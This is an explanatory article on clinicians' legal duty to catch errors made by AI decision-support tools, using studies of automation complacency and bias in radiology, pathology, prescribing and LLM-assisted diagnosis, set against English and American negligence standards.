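# Clinicians' duty to catch the errors of AI decision support, and automation complacency

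## What does a clinician do with a decision-support tool, and what does negligence law ask?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an alert about a prescription, a mark on a scan, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. The clinician reads the advice and then decides, and courts generally hold the clinician responsible for the decision. Clinicians therefore have to notice when the software is wrong. People tend to do this badly because of what researchers call automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable so far.

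Suppose a man of 74 who takes a blood thinner falls at home, hits his head and arrives at an emergency department at two in the morning. Staff scan his head, and software analyses the images and reports no bleed. The trainee radiologist on call also sees no bleed and reports the scan as normal, so the emergency doctor sends the man home. But there is a thin layer of blood over the surface of his brain. It grows overnight, and by the time he returns he has permanently lost the use of his right arm. A week later a senior colleague opens the first scan and sees the blood straight away.

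The man is invented, but both software and doctors do miss bleeds. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three commercial tools over 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The scans included 176 with bleeding, of which the tools missed 68, 64 and 17. The on-call radiologists, usually trainees, had read the same scans without any of the three tools and missed 24. The specialists who read every scan again within a few days missed eight. (A bleed that all three tools and both doctors missed would have counted as a normal scan, so the real totals may be higher.)

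The on-call doctors missed only about one in seven of the 176 bleeds overall, but they missed seven of the 17 that the best tool missed. Seventeen is a small number, but the pattern is plausible because a faint bleed is hard for both software and people to detect. So a doctor can agree with a wrong "no bleed" without having relied on the software, and it may be very difficult to tell afterwards whether the doctor relied on it.

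### What each kind of tool shows, and what checking it takes

Prescribing alerts are probably the most familiar kind of decision-support tool. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows a warning if the combination breaks a rule. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which means rejecting or dismissing the advice. Checking an alert mostly means looking things up, such as whether the patient still takes the other drug, how old the kidney test is, and whether the interaction is serious at this dose. An alert that fails to appear is much harder to catch, since the doctor would have to look for interactions on every prescription as if the software did not exist.

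Marks on images show the same asymmetry. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a bleed detector used at a British company whose radiologists read urgent scans remotely for hospitals. The software scores each scan from 0 to 1, and a threshold converts the score into a yes or a no. When the result was yes, the radiologist saw a priority flag in the list of waiting scans and an extra image with the suspected bleed outlined. A no was shown only by the absence of both.

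A radiologist can check an outline by looking inside it and deciding whether the bright patch is blood. The false marks in the audit came mostly from patients who had moved in the scanner, tumours and calcium deposits. If the tool marks nothing, the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check that result. Wrong results also slow radiologists down. In one study that *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises, median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the tool flagged a bleed that was not there, and by 1 minute 5 seconds when it missed one.

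A clinician given a risk score has no image to check it against. Michelle Mello, who teaches the subject to clinicians, gives a fictional example in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A hospital tool scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts at least a 25% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One patient's vital signs are already unusual because of chronic illness and recent surgery. No alert comes, the nurse notices his decline too late, and he dies. She could not have reworked a 60-item calculation at the bedside. She could have examined the patient and formed her own view, but that is roughly the work the hospital bought the tool to reduce.

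One patient's outcome can rarely prove a risk score wrong. If a tool puts the risk at 10% and the patient falls ill, the score may still have been sound, since one in ten such patients should fall ill. Judging whether the scores are sound requires results from many patients, which a nurse on a ward does not see.

The newest kind of decision support is advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The clinician types a question and gets a few paragraphs with a recommendation and reasons. OpenEvidence, an American service for clinicians, draws its answers from a curated set of medical sources and cites them, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Clinicians can open these sources to check the advice, but there are a lot of them. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) sent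 the service 150 standard questions and got 4,979 citations, or about 33 per question. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the cited papers support the answers, which a busy doctor would most need to check. The doctor also has to ask whether the question left out something about the patient that would have changed the answer.

How many clinicians use such tools depends on what one counts. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's higher figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Much of this use is paperwork. The survey found that 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care,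 and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, a company with AI products of its own, said they used AI daily.

Usage logs are firmer evidence of how clinicians use LLM advice than surveys are. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, and that about half of their questions concerned clinical decisions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. The essay also highlights the finding that clinicians often ask about fields other than their own. Wrong answers are hardest to spot on such questions, which made up 88% of the total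 in emergency medicine, the highest share of any specialty, and 35% in the specialty with the lowest.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Whatever the tool, its advice is right or wrong and the clinician follows it or rejects it, which gives four combinations.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Good decision | Mistaken override: the patient loses the benefit of good advice |
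| **Tool is wrong** | The tool's error reaches the patient, as a commission or an omission error | The clinician catches the error |

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the tool, as when a doctor stops a blood thinner that the patient needs because the software outlined a calcium deposit as a bleed. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. So the man with the head injury suffered an omission error only if the radiologist would have seen the blood without the software's reassurance, and the Stockholm figures suggest that a trainee might well have missed it anyway.

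The British audit shows roughly how often each row of the table occurs. Experienced radiologists reviewed 1,315 scans for Pettet and colleagues and found that the tool was right on 1,230. Its 85 errors were 69 false marks, which could lead to commission errors, and 16 missed bleeds, which could lead to omission errors. The reviewers considered none of the missed bleeds significant, which is good news, though the authors came from the tool's developer and the company using it. At these rates, about one "no bleed" result in 72 is wrong, and nothing on the radiologist's screen distinguishes it from the other 71.

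A court has to judge a clinician's decision on what a competent clinician could have known at the time. The squares in the table depend on facts that came to light later, and the clinician had to decide without knowing which row the case was in. The table therefore can't establish whether the clinician was legally at fault, either in the two bad squares or in the others.

### What a claimant has to prove

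Negligence law allows a person harmed by someone else's carelessness to claim compensation. The four elements of a claim are duty, breach, causation and damage. In England, the claimant must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

A clinician's duty of care to a patient they treat is seldom disputed. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care in reading it, even if they never meet.

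Breach is conduct below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires of a clinician, measured against competent members of the same specialty. English courts apply this standard objectively and do not adjust it to each defendant's experience, so the radiologist in the example cannot argue in defence that trainees miss things. But the patient cannot prove breach just by showing that there was blood on the scan. Berz states that the law does not impose liability for a wrong choice as such, only for failing to make a reasonable one. The Stockholm specialists missed eight bleeds out of 176 on a second reading, even though they were not working a night shift. If every miss were a breach, even careful radiologists would eventually be negligent, and the term would no longer distinguish them from careless ones. Judges instead consider how the doctor made the decision, weighing how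 likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of taking more care.

To prove causation, the man has to show that a competent reading would have prevented his injury. He has a decent argument, because doctors who knew about the bleed could have reversed the blood thinner and kept him under observation. Many missed bleeds would not support such an argument. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, the software missed 11 bleeds, ten of them of low severity. Two of these patients later died in hospital, one of a massive stroke from a blocked vessel 20 days after admission and the other of a lung complication of COVID-19. Even if a doctor had carelessly missed the same two bleeds, the families would have struggled to prove that the miss caused the death.

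Mello notes that opaque software makes negligence even harder to prove, because a patient will find it difficult to show that the clinician was unreasonable to accept an output that nobody can explain.

Damage is the harm itself, here the lost use of an arm. A doctor who misses a bleed that heals without consequence may have been just as careless, but the patient has nothing to claim for.

### The standard of care in England and the United States

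Most arguments about AI errors turn on breach, and English and American courts have described the standard in somewhat different terms.

English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Medical practice on these precautions varied at the time, and the defendants won. Under the *Bolam* test, doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

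The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, qualified this in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old had suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed. The doctor had not come when nurses called her, so the judges had to decide what would have happened if she had. She said she would not have put a tube into the child's airway, and expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion supporting a doctor if it has no logical basis. They expected this to be rare, and the doctor's side won in *Bolitho*. According to Berz, Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought the word "responsible" already implied that the opinion must have a logical basis.

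American law varies from state to state, but the traditional standard is custom, meaning what physicians in the specialty ordinarily do. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls this a unique privilege, since no other group sets its own legal standard. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law influence courts without binding them, moved away from custom. Its new text defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Custom remains evidence of what is competent, but *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* explains that juries may in some cases override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. This moves American law closer to *Bolitho*, at least in states whose courts adopt the new text.

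Either country's test would lead to much the same evidence in the case of the man with the head injury. Radiologists would testify about what a competent colleague would have seen on that scan at two in the morning. Neither test specifies whether that colleague reads the scan unaided or just after seeing the software report no bleed.

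## Why do people miss the errors of a machine that is usually right?

Suppose the trainee radiologist had used the bleed detector for six months and never seen it fail. The trainee might then skim the scan because skimming had always been enough, which is automation complacency. Or the trainee might look carefully, notice a faint bright line along the skull, and dismiss it because the software had reported no bleed. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

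Many lapses fit both definitions. A radiologist who stops searching because the software outlined nothing is checking too little and letting the output replace a search. There are two terms largely because research on complacency began with people who supervised a machine while it did a task, and research on bias began with people who received a machine's advice.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews both sets of studies and argues that attention explains much of what they found, even when people don't believe the machine is infallible. People with several jobs to do attend to the ones that seem to need it, and a machine that has worked well for an hour doesn't seem to. So they look at its readings less often, or look without taking much in. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes the skipped checks seem unnecessary, and they check even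 less. With a decision aid, the advice also draws attention away from evidence that might contradict it.

### The simulator experiments

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel over four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those with variable automation. When monitoring was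 their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

The constant condition included automation that was constantly poor, so the machine's predictability seems to matter as well as its reliability. Changes in a machine's performance remind people that it can fail, and clinicians get no such reminder from a tool that performs much the same every day.

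Skitka measured what people gain from an aid as well as what they lose in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid was right for 88 of 100 events, silent for six and wrong for six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

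| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains when the other unaided scores are subtracted from the total.)

The aid helped its users on balance, since they gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about six where it failed. But they missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

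These students estimated that the aid failed to announce about 19% of events, when the true figure was 6%. Since they erred despite overestimating its failures, warning doctors that their software makes mistakes may achieve little. Students who made more errors of both kinds tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

People who follow an instruction that a gauge contradicts may have seen the gauge and discounted it, or they may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they were flying a damaged plane and had to shut down one of its two engines. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing, and the text stated how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with the more reliable source.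 Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also produced no general preference for the computer, though students often leaned towards whichever source called for action.

So the commission errors in the simulator probably came from not looking, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that bias and complacency share a cause. This is less reassuring for medicine than it sounds, because the scenario supplied the contradicting evidence and a percentage for its reliability, while a radiologist has to produce that evidence by reading the scan and has no percentage for how reliable the reading is.

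### What practice, instructions and a partner changed

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, so bored students working for course credit can't explain all of it. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if attention is the cause, because people practicing with a reliable machine mostly see it give correct answers.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation failed in similar ways. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots are already accountable for their flights, so the experimenter's demand may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful people may simply be more inclined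 to feel accountable.

In an experiment later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka tested the effects of instructions to participants and of working with a partner. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs on much the same simulator tasks. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they must. A further group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

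Neither the on-screen prompt nor a partner made a measurable difference. Students who knew only that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to verify followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. This result suggests that training and instructions can at least reduce automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that they cannot prevent it.

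Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because people given a wrong instruction know which gauge to check, while people given no instruction have to check them all.

The result for pairs needs some caution because Skitka gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to work on during the flight, so the co-pilot was often not watching. A co-pilot with no other task might have helped more, but hospitals rarely have a radiologist free to act only as a second checker. Skitka also reports that automation bias persisted when trained pilots flew in pairs at NASA, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

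### Which conditions make it worse

The best-supported condition for complacency is having several tasks at once, because the effect in the 1993 experiment disappeared when people had only one. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point to research that found automation bias in single tasks too, possibly because the output was hard to verify. A radiologist reading one scan in a quiet room may therefore be less safe than the 1993 result suggests.

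If so, the effort of checking matters as much as the number of tasks. Students in Skitka's study could check an instruction at a glance and often did not. Checking a "no bleed" result or a sepsis score takes far more effort, and people who skip an easy check are unlikely to do a harder one reliably.

By the same reasoning, time pressure should make people rely more on automation, but Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier research as mixed, with some studies finding less reliance when people were rushed. In their own study, 28 pathology experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. Findings on experience are also mixed. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but there is some evidence that experienced pilots are more prone to omission errors.

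### The arithmetic of rare errors

The rarer the errors, the fewer a doctor catches per check. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and a doctor checks half the cases at random and spots 80% of the errors in them. Those 500 cases contain about ten errors, so the doctor catches about eight, or one for every 63 checks, and misses the other 12.

If a better version of the tool makes only two errors in 1,000 cases and the doctor works as before, the 500 checked cases contain one error on average. The doctor catches an average of 0.8 errors, and 1.2 get through. The doctor now makes 625 checks for each error caught. If a check takes two minutes, that is about 21 hours of checking, up from about two.

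The average number of checks needed to catch one error is 1 ÷ (error rate × share of errors spotted). Checking more or fewer cases at random does not change this number. In the British audit, about one in 72 of the bleed detector's "no bleed" results was wrong. A radiologist who spotted 80% of such errors would need about 90 full readings to catch one.

The doctor also has fewer chances to learn that the better tool can fail. Over 1,000 cases, a doctor working this way is almost certain to catch at least one error if the tool makes 20. If it makes two, there is a 36% chance that the doctor catches none. The doctor would then have done 500 checks without finding an error, and might reasonably doubt that checking is worth the effort.

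Suppose the doctor responds by checking only one case in ten. The doctor then misses 92% of the tool's errors, up from 60%. But the new tool makes only two errors, so about 1.84 get through, compared with 12 under the old tool. Patients can therefore be safer overall even when the doctor catches a much smaller share of errors.

The example assumes that the doctor still spots 80% of the errors in the cases checked, which is probably too high when errors are this rare. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that people cannot sustain perfect attention. Even a modest lapse would matter. If the doctor spotted only half of the errors in the cases checked, each catch would take 1,000 checks.

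### Is it reasonable to check a reliable tool less?

One objection is that the doctor is behaving sensibly, because checking takes time that other patients need and each check brings less benefit as the tool improves. Similarly, people are not considered biased for checking a new calculator less than they would check a child's homework.

The reply is partly right. A check is worth doing if the error rate, times the chance of spotting an error, times the harm that catching it would prevent, exceeds the value of the time the check takes. For the better tool in the example, catching an error has to be worth more than 21 hours of a doctor's time. Checking would clearly be worthwhile if every error were a bleed that would leave someone unable to use an arm, but many tool errors are harmless. If only one caught error in 20 would have hurt anyone, preventing one injury takes more than 400 hours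 of checking, and a hospital could plausibly do more good with those hours elsewhere.

However, checking the advice may be worth less to the doctor than to the patient, because the doctor spends the time and the patient suffers the harm. In a related economic model by Mackowiak, of the European Central Bank, people can process only a limited amount of information. They are unprepared for a situation when it is unlikely and the right action in it is unrelated to the right action in normal times. Having to reject the advice of a normally reliable tool seems to fit both conditions. The model also requires that people gain more from an action when others take it too, which fits medicine less obviously. Under some conditions, society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events, even though each person's inattention is rational.

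The experiments don't clearly refute the reply. Errors had little consequence for Skitka's students, and the joystick task needed their constant attention. Perhaps they were right to trust the aid and concentrate on steering, especially as they scored better overall with it. We can't call them complacent without knowing how often they should have checked the gauges, and a count of missed events doesn't show that. Someone who checks as often as they should will still miss errors in the cases they don't check.

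*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate how often people should check automation. It works out the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, and compares this with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. The researchers consider this inconsistent with complacency, since growing complacency should have made people less efficient. But the model doesn't support checking a reliable machine less often, because its best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

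Telling sensible reliance from bias therefore requires evidence about checking as well as about errors. For a radiologist, the evidence about checking might be a record of which images they opened and for how long. A doctor who relies on the tool sensibly will check more when it has recently got worse, when the patient is at high risk, or when checking is easy. Bias looks more like the behaviour of Skitka's students, who thought the aid failed far more often than it did and still followed its wrong instructions when a glance would have revealed the error.

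The man who fell at home was 74, took a blood thinner and had hit his head, so a bleed was both more likely and more dangerous for him than for most people who have a head scan. A radiologist could hardly call it rational to save effort by skimming his scan as quickly as a healthy 20-year-old's, however good the software's record was.

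## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Estimates from experiments on clinicians range from about 7% to 80%, largely because researchers count different things. Suppose a tool advises a doctor on 100 scans and is wrong on ten of them. The doctor would have misjudged three of those ten without the tool, but misjudges six with it. One researcher might report that the doctor erred in 60% of the cases with wrong advice, another that wrong advice doubled the risk of error, and another that the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 3% of all cases. Three of the six errors behind the 60% figure would have happened anyway, so a study must also measure how doctors perform without the tool to show how much harm the advice did.

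### Computer marks on mammograms

Much of the early evidence comes from breast screening, where clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD) long before today's AI tools. CAD software marks spots on a mammogram for the reader to look at again, but does not classify them as cancerous or benign.

In a British study, 50 readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). On average, the software made no difference to how well they detected cancer. But it swayed their decisions in both directions, Eugenio Alberdi said at a 2008 conference covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. When CAD marked nothing, readers were less likely to recall the woman for further tests, whether or not she had cancer. When it marked a harmless spot, they were more likely to recall her than without the software.

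Alberdi's team also examined the readers' notes on individual spots in the cancer cases. In 13.5% of recalls, the reader had picked out a spot that was not the cancer, so some apparently correct decisions were lucky. The team also found that a mark made readers more suspicious of a spot, although CAD's designers meant marks only to direct attention. A radiologist in the audience objected that raising suspicion was the purpose of CAD. That seems fair, since a mark is some evidence of cancer, but a wrong mark will sometimes mislead readers who treat marks as evidence.

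Povyakalo and colleagues found that the effect of CAD varied with the reader's skill, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports. CAD raised sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless spots, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. Six is a small sample, but the best readers had the most to lose because they would have found many of the unmarked cancers on their own. Alberdi reported that better readers were less likely to change their responses because of wrong marks, so most of the drop may have come from cancers that CAD failed to mark.

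Results with CAD were also disappointing in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues measured how often readers would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, and found 87.1% with CAD and 91.9% without it. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from readers following wrong marks or being reassured by the absence of a mark. But they suggest that a tool can make doctors less accurate overall, and American clinics had widely adopted CAD before anyone knew this.

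### Where the 26% figure comes from

Papers on automation bias often repeat that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Kate Goddard calculated the figure in her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Some writers credit her, but Rosbach and colleagues credit Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017). Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care, and complained that few had tested automation bias against a control condition.

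Goddard pooled four studies that had a control group. In three, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a wrong computer reading. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders. Clinicians with the computer output made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) for those without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that the computer output multiplied the risk of a wrong decision by 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

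The 26% is a relative increase in risk, so it doesn't mean that clinicians follow 26% of wrong advice. The absolute risk rose by about 12 percentage points. At these rates, nearly four in five of the wrong decisions made with the computer would have happened without it.

Goddard fairly called the analysis small and indicative. The nursing study fits poorly in it because a typed order is not really advice. The effect on treatment can be much larger than the pooled figure. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 trainee doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it.

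Four other studies in Goddard's review counted how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a computer. This happened in 6% to 11% of all cases, including those where the computer was right, so clinicians must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. Goddard also reports the benefit for two of the studies. In one, clinicians switched to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. In the other, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians changed 7% of their answers from right to wrong.

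### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The most frequently cited modern experiment produced much larger numbers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was a new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

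| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the very experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly. This group had over 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups. This kind of commission error can lead to an unnecessary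 biopsy.

A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, is a little generous in crediting the experiment with strong internal validity for comparing each radiologist's results under right and wrong suggestions. The wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, which may have been harder. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, so nobody can say how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated incorrectly anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step.

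In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI tool. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements both times. They included cases that the tool had actually got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and put marks on 14 normal mammograms.

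On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Because these readers could find most of the cancers on their own, this drop is better evidence of harm than the results for Dratsch's radiologists.

False marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly marked normal cases when they worked alone, and 39% when they could see the marks. Perhaps they found the marks easy to dismiss, and took the absence of marks elsewhere as a reason to drop false alarms of their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the tool had put three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when unaided, and two did so with the tool. Goddard describes a similar finding from 2001,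 in which readers could disregard CAD's false marks because the marks were generally in different places from human false alarms.

But the readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Eye tracking offers some evidence that they searched differently with the tool. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this was the mechanism, and that readers searched less when the output was reassuring. The difference is only about 6%, though, which seems small compared with the fall in cancers found. Readers may also have looked directly at some cancers and discounted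 them.

Pesapane's own experiment tested subtler errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and later with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by a single category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases when the AI gave no explanation, and the least experienced readers were the most susceptible. This is well below the error rates among Dratsch's radiologists, but those rates include mistakes that the radiologists might have made without AI.

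### Pathologists and a real model's errors

Rosbach and colleagues studied the task of estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist overestimates the percentage and the laboratory tests a sample with too few tumour cells, the result can be falsely negative and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

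The 28 experts estimated the percentage for 20 images without help, and again at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. About half of the model's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, where the model's prediction was. In 29 others, an expert followed a correct prediction from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

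The 7% probably understates how readily the experts accepted wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But the advice may not have caused every harmful switch, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes change from a right answer to a wrong one without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without a ten-second limit, but the average error in those cases rose from about 19 percentage points without the limit to 28 with it.

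On average, the experts' final estimates were about halfway between their first estimate and the model's. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. But the experts still moved towards the model's poor predictions, although they moved less.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

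*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial of whether physicians would catch an LLM's errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

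Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from vignettes, which are short written case descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and the usual medical references. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

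Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

The effect of each wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. Three of the six vignettes contained no planted error, so if the two groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

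Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether they did better than untrained physicians would have. It does show that 20 hours was not enough to protect them. A further trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 physicians who had also had AI training.

Doctors may keep following wrong advice even after they see how patients fare. *Doctors continued to trust wrong AI prompts despite data on recovery* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute in which 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classified each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. The doctors often followed the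 system's wrong classifications even though the outcomes pointed the other way. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug did not work at all. People find it difficult to judge a treatment from a series of individual cases even without AI, so the experiments may have partly measured that difficulty.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, and that its result can be explained without anything special about AI. They are right about the trial itself, which compared wrong advice from ChatGPT with mostly right advice from ChatGPT and had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point gap could be due to good advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the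 other.

Gaube and colleagues had already tested whether the source of advice matters. People wrote all of the advice in their experiment, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to Roy and colleagues, wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had. This supports the objection, because if doctors were especially inclined to accept advice from machines, wrong advice should have reduced their accuracy more when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

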